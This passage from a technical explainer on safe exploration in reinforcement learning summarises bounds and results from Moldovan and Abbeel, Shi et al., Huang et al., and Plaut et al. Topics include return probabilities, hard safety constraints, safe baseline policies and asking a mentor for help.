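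Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower limit on the probability of returning. They plan with the average model $\bar p$ and subtract a penalty at every step. The penalty is half the expected L1 distance between the true distribution and the average one:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\big\|p(\cdot\mid s,a)-\bar p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

Like inflated costs, the penalty covers the effect of model errors. The agent first finds the best return policy under this penalty. It then solves an ordinary constrained MDP for the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised chance of return high enough.

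The lower limit can be quite pessimistic. In the earlier example of a state that is equally likely to be harmless or a trap, the average model predicts that the robot always gets out eventually, but the true chance is one half. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the lower limit $v$ satisfies $v=-0.5+0.5\cdot1+0.5\,v$, so it is zero. Half the penalty would make it equal to the true chance. Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their grid tests that the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

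The method was tested in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up. It started with a rough height map from satellite images and could measure nearby terrain from a distance. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
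|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

Even the strictest safety constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, because without one it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 computed from the average model alone did as badly as no constraint. The rover could explore safely because it had a map and could see ahead, but a robot in the two-button problem has no map and can't see ahead.

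### When every step must be safe

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study a requirement with no averaging at all, in which a safety value must stay below a limit at every step. They prove that over $K$ runs of $H$ steps, any safe algorithm can lose reward of at least

$$\max\Big\{\frac{mH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac{H}{24\,\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

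Here $m$ is the number of features that describe a transition, and $\Delta$ is the safety margin of a policy the agent knows at the start, minus an allowance for how much the safety value varies between possible next states. The bound assumes that $K$ is at least 32 times the bound. For runs of ten steps with rewards of at most 1, the second term is 42 when $\Delta$ is 0.1 and about 4,200 when $\Delta$ is 0.01, which is more than the maximum total reward from 400 runs. No algorithm can avoid this loss, whereas some of the large numbers in earlier sections came from loose proofs.

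Shi and colleagues' own algorithm does learn safely with high probability, but besides the safe starting policy, it must know which next states are possible after each action. They argue that an agent that doesn't know the possible next states either avoids a good action because of a danger that cannot occur, and so loses reward in every run, or overlooks a danger that can occur. They also assume that transition probabilities and safety values are linear in the features, so that safe steps provide evidence about untried ones. The agent must also be able to move gradually from a known safe action towards a new one, which the two buttons do not allow because there are no steps between them.

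### Reversible mistakes and safe baselines

Most learning theory avoids the two-button problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because it returns to the start after every run. Some guarantees make this assumption implicitly by comparing the agent with the best possible behaviour from the state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in "Hell" counts as successful by this standard, since no action there makes a difference any more.

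The other common answer is prior knowledge, usually a safe baseline policy. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) say that an agent that starts with no information cannot avoid violations while exploring, and they show how much a baseline helps. Their agent explores without a reward and later has to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. In each run, it considers only policies whose estimated cost plus a margin for error stays within the budget, and chooses the one it can learn most from. It can also mix a riskier policy with the baseline, as OptPess-LP does, so it still collects data on risky state-action pairs, but more slowly.

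If only the exploration has to be safe, and total cost and reward are scaled to at most 1 per run, the number of runs is at most of order

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\Big(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1{d^2}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the baseline's margin, $\zeta$ is the largest margin of any policy and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. Without a constraint, the bound is $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio between the two approaches $1/\zeta^2$, a constant, which is the sense in which safety costs "nearly" nothing.

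However, the constant can be large. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and both margins at 0.4, the bound is about 6.6 times the one without a constraint. For the delivery robot, with its budget of 0.05 and the road as its baseline, $d$ is 0.02 and $\zeta$ is at most 0.05, so the bound is at least 10,400 times the unconstrained one. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, the unconstrained bound is 500,000 runs and the constrained bound is over five billion.

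The result also depends on limiting expected cost, which lets the agent try an unknown action in a small share of runs. The hard constraint used by Shi and colleagues forbids this.

### Asking for help

An agent could solve the two-button problem by asking one question of someone who knows what the buttons do. In larger problems, it can't ask at every step, so it has to recognise when it needs help.

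Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. They assume that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a nearby one: the risk differs by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. Even with this assumption, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, including when the mentor never would.

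The proof divides a line of possible states into sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so about 450,000 of its actions are wrong. Each wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the million steps is about one in 77,000.

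The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent predicts the mentor's action and looks for a nearby state in which the mentor has chosen that action. If it finds one, it acts on the prediction, and otherwise it asks the mentor. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

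In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with irreversible dynamics, infinitely many states and no restarts. Both the reward lost compared with the mentor and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to logarithms and constants, where $n$ is the number of coordinates that describe a state. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 with one coordinate and 530,000 with ten. To halve the share of steps with a question, the agent needs 16 times as many steps with one coordinate and about four million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on asking at every step when $n$ is large.

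A mentor can also protect against harms that the designer forgot. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes costs or rewards. The 2024 safety bound holds for every risk function that satisfies the assumption about nearby states. If the mentor keeps away from fire doors, the robot will too, even though nobody has written down a cost for blocking them. A careless mentor also passes on bad habits, because the bounds only compare the agent with the mentor.

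Neither paper reports experiments, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Neural ensembles are not reliable enough to serve as one. With a finite list of states, visit counts identify unfamiliar states exactly. If the mentor always does the same thing in the same state, the warehouse robot needs to ask at most 100 questions, one for each cell.
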